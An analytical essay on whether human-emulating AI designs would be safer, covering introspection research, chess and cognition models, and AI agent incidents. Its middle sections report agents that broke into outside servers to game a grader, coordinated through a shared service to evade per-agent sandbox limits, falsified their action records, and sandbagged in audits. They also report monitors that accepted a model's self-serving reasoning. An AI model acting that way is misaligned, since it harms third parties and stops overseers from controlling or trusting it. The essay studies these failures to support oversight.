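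These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of the nine features and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reason to attend to the position of the stockings and wouldn't have considered it a good basis for choosing them. People can often report what they deliberately weighed, but they seldom report an influence they didn't notice. The hint experiments found a similar weakness in language models, which often left quick influences out of their written reasoning.

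### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed an explanation that fits this pattern. In their model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, and the person can put it into words while it is there. Someone who explains a decision later has to retrieve the information from long-term memory and may fill the gaps by guessing, and can only guess if they never attended to the information.

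Ericsson and Simon argue that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, participants could not have answered the questions from memory. Some were asked too late, and others were in effect asked why they had behaved differently from another group, although they had never compared themselves with it.

Reports that people give during a task look far more reliable. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule on each trial and put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave were consistent with where they placed the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But these were simple tasks with explicit rules, and the agreement doesn't show why people had settled on a particular rule.

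Talking might also change how people think. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking improved their performance, so it probably changed their reasoning too. Other experimenters, however, found that talking made people worse at puzzles that need a sudden insight.

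Even the best think-aloud transcripts leave a lot out. Ericsson and Simon found that people tend to talk less when a task becomes demanding and rarely report steps that practice has made automatic. In one memory study, people learned pairs of items by linking them through a third. After ten extra rounds of practice, fewer of them reported using the link. In terms of the six claims, thinking aloud can be fairly faithful but is incomplete, so a transcript is better evidence for the thoughts it contains than for the absence of others.

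This makes experts hard to copy. An accountant adding 47 and 38 may just say 85, without the "carry the one" that a child may say. One chess player who commented on Conjecture's proposal said they looked only a few moves ahead, no further than they had as a beginner. Most of their good moves came from an intuition, trained on many games and puzzles, that no explanation could pass on.

### What an emulation would copy

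If a system learned perfectly to explain itself as people do, it would also reproduce people's errors. A system that copied one of the shoppers would favour the right-most stockings and then cite their quality as the reason. Its explanation would be legible and humanlike but unfaithful. This could happen even if nobody intended it, because language models learn from a lot of text in which people justify their decisions afterwards.

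Conjecture wants to copy the steps of human reasoning, not people's explanations of it. This gives a CoEm one advantage over a person, because its builder can make each step depend on the output of the last. A program written from think-aloud transcripts could therefore follow its stated reasoning more faithfully than the people who produced the transcripts followed theirs.

But the transcripts still have gaps, which are largest where people are most skilled. Filling these gaps with trained networks would put what Conjecture calls Magic in the steps that contribute most to the system's performance. For intuitive skills, an emulation may not be able to reproduce everything an expert does without hidden computation.

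Johansson and colleagues' trick also suggests an easy test for any component that explains its own output. A tester could replace the output with a different one and ask the component for its reasons. If it defends the substitute as readily as its real answer, overseers shouldn't treat its explanations as a record of what it did. They should instead rely on what it recorded while working, after checking that those records affect the result.

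### Matching people's chess moves

Conjecture's example was a machine that plays chess well for the same reasons people do. The closest existing systems are the Maia models, which are built to play the move a person would play, whether or not it is the best one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced them, found that weakening an ordinary chess engine doesn't make it play like a weaker person. Maia instead uses the type of neural network used in AlphaZero, trained on human games from the website Lichess.

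Each of the nine original models predicts the moves of players around one rating, from 1100 (fairly weak) to 1900 (a strong club player). They predict between about 46% and 52% of moves exactly, depending on the model and the players. No model could get close to 100%, because players choose different moves in the same position. If half of players would castle, three in ten would advance a pawn and the rest would exchange pieces, then the best possible prediction is right only half the time.

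Each model predicts best near its own level. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with one that accounts for both players' ratings, and it predicted better than two of the originals at almost every combination of ratings. This shows that, at least in chess, developers can train a system to play at a chosen level of human skill, which is encouraging for Conjecture's hope of keeping a system within the human range.

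Maia's agreement with human moves is much weaker evidence that it chooses them for the same reasons. Maia chooses a move without searching through possible continuations. A club player may sacrifice a bishop after working out that it wins the queen three moves later, while Maia may choose the same sacrifice because people have often made it in similar positions. In an unusual position where the sacrifice fails, the two would probably choose different moves, because the player can calculate that it fails and Maia can't search ahead.

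*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. The paper presents a method that is meant to do this, and reports a 25% improvement in predicting players' moves. If this result holds up, modelling how people think may predict them better than copying their moves, which would favour Conjecture's approach. But better predictions wouldn't prove that the model of their thinking was correct.

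Mistakes are the most important moves for safety, and *Maia-2* found that all the models it tested were worse at predicting them. Players try to avoid mistakes, so the bad moves they do make are more random. A system could therefore match most of a player's sensible moves and still blunder in different positions. Human error is still partly predictable, since the original Maia project trained a network to recognise positions in which people are likely to blunder. A claim that a system fails as people do needs evidence about mistakes specifically, which a high score for matching moves doesn't provide.

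### Centaur and its critics

Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied a similar idea to psychology as a whole. They further trained one of Meta's open language models on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 experiments. The data describe each experiment in ordinary language, including the instructions and the participants' choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a participant will choose next.

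Centaur predicts people's responses well. Even a critical paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, says that it outperformed existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Psychologists design most of those models for a single kind of task, so beating nearly all of them with one model is a considerable achievement. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports an accuracy of up to 64%. Critics dispute Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

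#### Human choices without human limits

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the experiments it had learned from. They found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025).

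The memory result is unsurprising given the architecture. A person has to hold the digits in mind, but a transformer can reread them in its input each time it produces the next one. Training on human choices would not be expected to remove this ability from Centaur unless those choices depended on forgetting long lists.

This is probably the most important finding about Centaur for a CoEm. A system that predicts human choices very well can still have abilities that no person has, and comparing it with ordinary human data would not reveal them. Defenders of Centaur can fairly reply that it was meant to predict behaviour in experiments, not to have a human memory. A builder who promises a bounded system can't use that defence, because the system's limits have to hold in situations that nobody has tested.

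#### The right answer from the wrong information

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the separate problem that a model can predict people's choices without using information about the task. If a participant has picked the left of two slot machines nine times in a row, a model can predict a tenth left choice simply because people often repeat themselves. Live Science also reports on a newer study suggesting that Centaur was mostly good at memorising patterns.

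Experimenters can check for such shortcuts by changing the instructions. Participants told to lose as much money as possible would switch machines. A model that still predicted the left machine would be relying on the pattern of earlier choices, even if it had been very accurate under the original instructions.

#### Behaviour and the process behind it

Some critics think that even perfect predictions of people's choices wouldn't show that a model reasons as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. Centaur could probably learn any data with enough regularity, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that someone who compares only outputs may judge a system that thinks equivalent to one that doesn't.

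The mechanism behind a system's humanlike behavior matters because it determines how the system behaves in situations nobody has tested. The digit test shows how abruptly a close match with human behavior can end. One can object that a system which behaved as a person would in every possible situation would be safe enough whatever its mechanism, but nobody can test every situation.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* criticises Centaur but calls Psych-101 a valuable resource for training and testing models, and Science (2025) reports that other sceptics also see the dataset's potential. Builders of a CoEm could use Psych-101 to check whether their system makes the same errors as people on tasks it wasn't designed for.

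The shortcomings of Maia and Centaur show that a high rate of agreement with people, the easiest evidence for a CoEm's builders to collect, would not be enough. They don't show that a CoEm would fail, because neither model is a CoEm; both learned from people's choices end to end.

### Whether human failures are the safe kind

Conjecture expects a system that successfully emulates human reasoning to "default to human-like failure modes" when something goes wrong. Organisations have a great deal of practice with such failures, while nobody has comparable experience with those of an unfamiliar kind of mind. For example, organisations know that clerks get tired, misread figures and occasionally steal, so they require a second signature on large payments and bring in auditors.

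Some researchers who want to build AI by imitating the essential computations of human cognition argue that it is appropriate, and even crucial, to reason about such a system as if it were a person, though this is usually a mistake with AI. They also suggest that basic social drives may be necessary for developing human abilities and could help make such systems friendly.

The suggestion about social drives is hard to reconcile with Conjecture's plan to leave out most emotions and desires. Conjecture itself notes that laws rely on people's emotional, cultural and self-preservational constraints as well as their limited ability. Fines deter people who want to keep their money, and prison deters people who value freedom, but neither would deter a system without those desires. If the builders put the desires back in, the system would have its own reasons to avoid being switched off or corrected.

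People also deceive each other, and we can be familiar with a failure without being able to contain it. Two commenters on Conjecture's proposal argued about how well institutions manage this. One said that food companies don't routinely and knowingly add poison to their products, which is an improvement on Victorian times. The other answered that some companies had begun adding sesame, a dangerous allergen for some people, so that they couldn't be held responsible for failing to keep it out. Both points seem fair. Institutions have learned to contain many human failures, but it took generations of accidents and new rules, and people keep finding ways around the rules.

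A third reader defended the approach by arguing that builders don't have to copy the average person. If some people are reliably honest, an emulation of them could be too. But this would work only if the builders knew which parts of those people's reasoning made them honest. Another commenter made the more general point that copying people's safety properties seems to require understanding why people have them.

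Many familiar limits on people also come from their circumstances, not from how they reason. An employee sleeps, can be in only one place, and works among colleagues who may notice a change in behaviour. Running an emulation as many fast copies removes these limits, and copying can weaken a safeguard even at normal speed. Suppose two clerks must both approve each invoice, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a forged one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that both approve a forged invoice is 1 in a million. If the company replaces them with two copies of a CoEm that are each as careful as a clerk but respond identically to the same invoice, the second approval adds no protection and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000.

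The human range isn't fixed either. One reader observed that people were bad at arithmetic until they had a good way of writing numbers, and then became surprisingly good at it. Better notation or tools might likewise let an emulation do things no person has yet done, without changing its basic reasoning.

The argument from familiarity is therefore most convincing for a single emulation that works at human speed, in a job people already do, under the usual supervision. Each departure from those conditions makes experience with people less relevant.

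### Telling emulated reasoning from imitated answers

To separate the two, testers would have to change one step of the reasoning and see which answers change with it. Suppose transcripts show that people multiply 47 by 6 by adding 40 × 6 and 7 × 6. If someone using this method wrongly believes that 7 × 6 is 48, the error should appear in every problem that needs that step and in no others:

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer with the false belief |
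|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 | 102 | 108 |
| 27 × 6 | 162 | 168 |
| 47 × 6 | 282 | 288 |
| 43 × 6 | 258 | 258 |

A system that emulates the method should give the answers in the last column as soon as its builder changes that one step. A network that only learned to predict people's answers would have no obvious step to change and might need new examples of the altered answers.

One such change would not be enough, because an ordinary language model might get the same answers if its prompt included the false multiplication. The testers should therefore also tighten people's limits, which they could do by asking volunteers to remember six digits while calculating or by giving them less time, and record which errors become more common. The builders would reduce the system's working memory or number of steps to match. If people under this load mostly forget to carry, the system should too. A system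 that could recall 256 digits would probably not be affected by the load.

The builders should study one group of volunteers, write down the steps they think people use, and predict the errors. Outside testers should then choose the changes to the test and compare the system with a second group the builders have never seen. They should also run the test on a Centaur-style predictor trained on the first group's answers. If the predictor's errors shift as people's do, the test is too easy and cannot distinguish emulation from imitation.

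If the emulation is the only system whose errors still match people's after the problems change in ways nobody prepared it for, its builders have good evidence that it reasons in a humanlike way. If it matches people only on the original problems, it has the same limitation as Centaur, and human experience is a poor guide to how it will fail on other problems.

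## What deployed systems, incidents and expert interviews show

Tests cover only the problems that testers think of. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation not designed to study deceit or teamwork. Incidents like this can reveal behaviour that no experimenter would have looked for, because they involve long tasks, real computers and whatever habits the models learned in training.

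Incidents are also harder to interpret than experiments. They have no control group, nobody knows for certain why a model acted as it did, and the company that owns the model decides who may read its reasoning. Investigators can study only the incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs for break-ins by its Claude models and reported three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful rate, because most of those runs probably offered no access to outside systems.

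### How the Hugging Face attack came about

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

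OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but some stuck agents found they could leave messages for others in a shared service for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product.

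The attack resulted from the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be graded. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool this nonexistent grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about it.

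### What the reasoning showed about motives

A log of a break-in can look much the same whether the intruder wants data, money or a base for further attacks. The chains of thought gave the investigators far more to go on. They had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for recruits:

| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
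|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. By the same method, about 60% of the agents were mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or records. OpenAI instead describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of someone else's attempt might contain both a solution and a clue about grading. The agents' reasoning is good evidence that they were trying to cheat on a test, but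 it doesn't show which kind of cheating mattered most.

It also showed that agents recognised they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked on the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that vetoed it had found the Hugging Face credentials and devised the first successful attack.

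A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

The agents plainly wrote that their actions were unauthorised and then carried them out. Legible reasoning can therefore accompany unsafe action. The text would have been very useful to someone who was reading it at the time and could stop the agents.

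### Why readable reasoning did not prevent the attack

Nobody acted on the text in time. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI began stopping the runs only on 19 July, after another alert about unusual use of credentials. Hugging Face had locked the agents out of its own systems six days earlier.

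Afterwards, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that agents had probed their surroundings and communicated without permission increasingly often as training went on. The warning signs were therefore in the text, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the finding doesn't show that an ordinary monitor would have caught them. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the company had used weaker safeguards for internal evaluations.

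Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. For example, one agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the message board. The investigators noticed no outright lies by their analysis agents, but were not confident they would have detected any.

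Their access also affected what they found. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 selected transcripts, which turned out to cover about 30% of the relevant activity. They didn't learn until the third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

#### Records that the agents had falsified

The agents tampered with their records to fool the imaginary grader. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found at least one entry that falsely recorded a command or its output. All of these were small, obvious tests of the method, but METR might have missed more careful falsification.

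A search found no examples of the agents falsifying their reasoning, and one agent's reasoning included the question of whether its thoughts were logged. The investigators suggest that OpenAI's policy of not training on chains of thought may have kept the model from adjusting its reasoning for graders who might read it. If so, the policy helped preserve the best evidence about the incident. This benefit may not last, because future models could learn from published accounts like this one that investigators read such reasoning.

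Some of the action records here were false while the model's reasoning appeared to be intact, though overseers usually trust action records more than reasoning. A CoEm's inspectors would depend heavily on records of which step ran and what it received. Its builders would need to keep those records where no component could alter them, and test whether a component with a reason to alter them could do so.

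### What limits on single agents missed

OpenAI had limited each agent separately. Each had its own sandbox and a fixed computation budget, and it stopped running when it submitted an answer. Agents used the message board to get around all of these limits. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to organise hundreds of others. Some agents set up scripts to report on the real grading process after the agents had submitted their answers. An agent working alone could not have used that information, because it would already have stopped running.

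Some agents agreed to ruin their own chances to help the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early for an experiment, then wrote that its prospects were probably near zero anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The investigators believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run.

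A forecast based on testing one isolated agent could therefore have been badly wrong about 1,200 of them, even if it was right about that agent. This is a real example of a problem known from theory, that the safety of a whole is hard to infer from the safety of its parts. Monitoring was also harder. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the same organiser. The transcript of any one of those nine would have shown an agent doing an odd, narrow job whose purpose was clear only from other transcripts.

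Because the agents communicated in text, a plan that took days to develop left a long written record, as the theory of opaque serial depth predicts. This supports using a depth limit to make agents write out their plans, but the limit can't ensure that anyone reads them.

Some of the failures were also humanlike. Agents joined in because others had, and one pressed another that was having second thoughts to honour its commitment. Companies have long experience of peer pressure among employees, but not of 53 agents with no previous contact finding each other and posting more than a thousand messages in three hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

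This evidence counts more against the idea that readable reasoning makes a system safe than against CoEm as a whole. Conjecture wanted to avoid swarms of autonomous agents, and CoEm forbids the kind of training on results that OpenAI found had rewarded some of the cheating. But CoEm's builders would also rely on controlling what each component receives. OpenAI had such a control, and information got around it through a shared service that nobody thought of as a communication channel. Builders could look for similar gaps by giving components impossible tasks, running many of them on the same infrastructure, and checking whether information passes between them outside the approved steps.

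### Anthropic's incidents: when the stated reason is doubtful

Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent, so they are better suited to testing whether the reasoning was faithful. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the four cases, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal anything.

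In July, the company had said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation, which is what their reasoning regularly stated. In September it withdrew this explanation, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them, to see whether their actions changed too. They did this in depth for three of the four incidents:

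| Model | What its reasoning said | What the re-runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its surroundings were simulated. | Clearer signs of reality made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. |
| An internal research model | It had reached a replica of the whole internet. It later realised that the internet was real, and stopped. | In most re-runs it carried on with the attack. |
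| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, and it was part of the exercise. | It attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised this. |

Opus 4.7's stated assumption seems to have influenced its behaviour, which changed when the researchers undermined the assumption. Mythos 5's stated belief seems to have had much less influence, although its reasoning was just as easy to read. Other tests also suggested this. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

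Reasoning like this can mislead an overseer even when the model is not hiding anything. Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought after the event. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. A separate set of monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

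The result with separate copies gives the component-based designs some support. A builder could have one component check whether a target is real and authorised, without giving it the task or the reasoning so far. That component may be less biased toward a convenient answer. This is only a suggestion from one incident, and a fresh component might lack context it needs.

It is hard to tell how far newer models have improved. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped in a real system.

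### Reasoning text that was hard to read

Some of the reasoning in these incidents was only partly legible. The Hugging Face agents wrote in clipped shorthand, such as "Main risk team wanted wait … but consensus GO". METR paraphrased many passages and marked the parts it was unsure of, labeling a few as unknown. It left out one passage to avoid giving a false impression of precision. It did not measure how often unclear passages occurred, and most of the transcripts came from the unreleased research model, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in public products.

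The reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a released model, sometimes contained repeated phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", which have no obvious meaning. A patient reader can often work out shorthand from context, but may not be able to do so with phrases like these.

Familiar words can also mislead readers. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. A test of whether a CoEm is legible should therefore use readers who are new to the system and check whether they have understood the text, since they may feel sure of a wrong reading.

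### What developers say they rely on

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper that Jakub Pachocki helped write, described readable reasoning as a promising but fragile opportunity for safety. Fourteen months later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki called reading chains of thought OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, but wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

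The bet depends on OpenAI's policy of not training on its models' reasoning. The company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly so that nobody would face pressure to tidy it up.

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down, as the measurements of Astra confirmed. Pachocki still considers the method critical, and hopes to strengthen it by training monitors that can also see a model's internal activity. His admission is fairly credible because he is OpenAI's chief scientist and is describing a weakness in the company's main method.

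The first of these reasons is a particular problem for systems built from readable steps. Developers can grade an ordinary model's public answer and leave its private chain of thought ungraded. In a CoEm, the messages between components are the reasoning, so a builder who grades those messages is also training on the reasoning. MONA may reduce the danger by keeping later results out of the grading, but the system still has no private reasoning that goes ungraded.

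Both companies also rely on other safeguards. OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and putting more computing power into monitoring. Anthropic treats secure infrastructure as one of several layers, alongside monitors and alignment training, and says that its models should behave well even when the other layers fail. Outsiders still depend on the companies for evidence. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the Hugging Face report, allowed only thirty verbatim passages of reasoning in it, and did not let the investigators run the research model. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up scrutiny to gain capability.

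### What 25 experts expected

Interviews can draw on what people inside AI companies know but have not published. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026), identifies more than twenty ways in which people could lose the ability to oversee AI systems. It is based on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, a review of published research, and the researchers' own analysis.

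They concluded that present methods mostly work but depend on properties that are likely to erode, and that the replacements are not ready. They considered chains of thought the most informative source for monitoring. Watching only a model's actions provides minimal oversight, which is enough only when harmful actions are obvious. They also warned about models that store memories as internal vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions. Either would be a serious problem for a CoEm, because it could change what a component does without changing any of the text its builders had approved.

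The experts disagreed about whether reasoning in internal vectors will replace reasoning in text. Vectors have advantages in capacity and cost, but text lets developers start from the enormous stock of human writing and works with existing tools. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that a switch to vectors would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight people now have. If that happened, a CoEm's builders could still require text between components, but the best new models would do much more hidden reasoning inside each call. The builders would then have to choose between weaker components and ones whose reasoning is harder to see.

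They also disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have, and how much this would matter. Suppose a component evaluates Go positions by a feature that no player has named. It could explain its choice in ordinary, readable words, but the explanation would be incomplete, at best a rough translation of what determined the choice. Copying human reasoning is meant to avoid this problem, though the trained networks inside a CoEm could still develop such concepts.

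Interviews like these are good for identifying ways oversight could fail. Agreement among experts with different employers is also some evidence, particularly when some of them work for companies that would prefer a more reassuring answer. But the 25 experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so their views are not fully independent. The probabilities in the report are the researchers' own judgements. Taylor and colleagues use "likely" for a 55% to 75% chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research, and they do not apply their ratings to systems far beyond human ability.

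The report has had some early success. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, it listed communication between agents as one of four places to look for signs of trouble. The written reasoning of OpenAI's next major model also became less informative, as the report had warned. But two successes out of more than twenty possible problems are too few to show that its probabilities are accurate, especially as some of the experts may already have known about unpublished cases. A fair check would also count the problems it rated as likely that never appeared.

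## How a fair comparison with end-to-end systems would be run

Nobody appears to have tested whether bounded designs are safer than end-to-end systems by giving both the same work and counting the harm each causes. Researchers have instead measured how much one model discloses, how much another can work out without showing it, and how many disks a structured system can move without a mistake. The easy ways of running a direct comparison would favour one side, so most of the difficulty is in setting fair rules.

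### Matching the two systems

Suppose two systems each attempt 100 office jobs. The end-to-end system completes 90 and causes two serious failures, such as deleting records it should have kept. The bounded system completes 30 and causes one. The bounded system looks twice as safe per attempt, but it is worse per completed job, with one failure for every 30 jobs compared with one for every 45. A system that did nothing would have a perfect safety record, so testers need to compare systems that are equally useful.

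Testers could match the two systems' performance by weakening the end-to-end system. Many models come in several sizes and can run at several levels of reasoning effort, so the testers could try different versions on a separate set of jobs until one completed about the same share as the bounded system. Both systems would then get the same jobs, tools, permissions and budget, including the wages of the people monitoring them. If the weakened system is cheaper to run, which is likely because requiring readable steps reduces capability, its operators could spend the savings on monitoring. Otherwise the bounded system would be more closely supervised, and the comparison would be unfair.

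Companies don't usually buy weakened models, so the testers should also run the strongest available end-to-end system, which many customers would use instead, and report its results separately.

People outside both teams should choose the jobs after the builders have finished their systems. Most should be ordinary work, but some should include temptations that have caused trouble before, such as an impossible task, a password left in a file, or a shared service that copies of a system could use to exchange messages.

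### What the testers would count

Before the trial starts, both teams need to agree on what counts as a serious failure, such as an unauthorised payment or a leaked patient record. Graders should judge the accounts, files and sent messages that remain after each job, without knowing which system did it. A system's own report of its work can mislead them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which sounded so honest that the cases marked as cheating looked like grading errors, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

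Failures do less damage if somebody notices them in time. For each failure, the testers would record when the first sign appeared, when the operators noticed it, and when the damage became irreversible. OpenAI received an alert weeks before it stopped its agents, so testers who checked only whether warning signs existed would have scored the Hugging Face attack as a monitoring success. The operators should be ordinary staff working ordinary hours. Testers should also count false alarms, because operators who get forty a day stop reading alerts.

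To test the claim that a system is bounded, both teams would publish forecasts in advance. For each of 200 listed tasks, they would state the probability *p* that outsiders could get their system to do it. The score for a task is

(*p* − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the outsiders succeed and 0 if they fail. Lower scores are better. A team that always says 50% scores 0.25. A team that says 90% or 10% each time, and is on the right side nine times in ten, averages 0.09. Under this rule, nobody can win with a forecast so vague that every result fits it. The outsiders would add tools, copies and running time, and would also search for abilities that nobody had listed.

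Evaluators should try to bring back abilities the builders say they have removed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Leahy and Alfour plan to teach a model selected pieces of knowledge and undo any lesson that has unwanted effects, but undoing a lesson might also only hide what the model learned.

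The last outcome is how much each system helps the people who correct it. Maintenance staff would receive a report of one fault, and the testers would record how long the staff took to find the cause, whether the repair held, and how many new faults it introduced. The testers would also tell both systems to stop halfway through jobs, then check whether they stopped and accurately reported what they had already done. Readable steps ought to give a bounded design a large advantage in repairs, so its proponents would have difficulty explaining why it did no better than the end-to-end system, if that were the result.

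### Flaws that the testers plant

Counting failures doesn't show how many the graders missed. Testers can get around this by planting a flaw and checking whether investigators who haven't been told what it is can find it.

Anthropic ran a blind audit of this kind in 2025, with a hidden objective as the planted flaw. The UK AI Security Institute adapted the idea to sandbagging, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to perform below their ability unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless models, which the earlier audit had not included. Some of these had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

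The investigators got one model out of five right, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. They were at least 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and wrote that only one model, Cedar, was fit for release. Cedar was a sandbagger that had learned to imitate the answers of a smaller, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like genuine errors.

In a second round of 80 hours, the investigators could also train the models. They caught Cedar because its scores jumped after training on a single correct example, but they still got only two of the five right. In later analysis, this kind of training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Testers in the trial should therefore train every system on some correct examples before they measure what it can do.

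Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, counting a practice game, and one team of investigators, so their results don't give a reliable detection rate. They also trained the underperformance in directly. A model that underperformed strategically without being trained to might be easier to catch, if its chain of thought revealed the strategy, or harder, if it adapted to the investigators.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automated the search, which allowed many more attempts. The researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted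 the behaviour. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less on models trained on examples of it. An audit method can therefore score well because the flaws it was tested on were easy to find.

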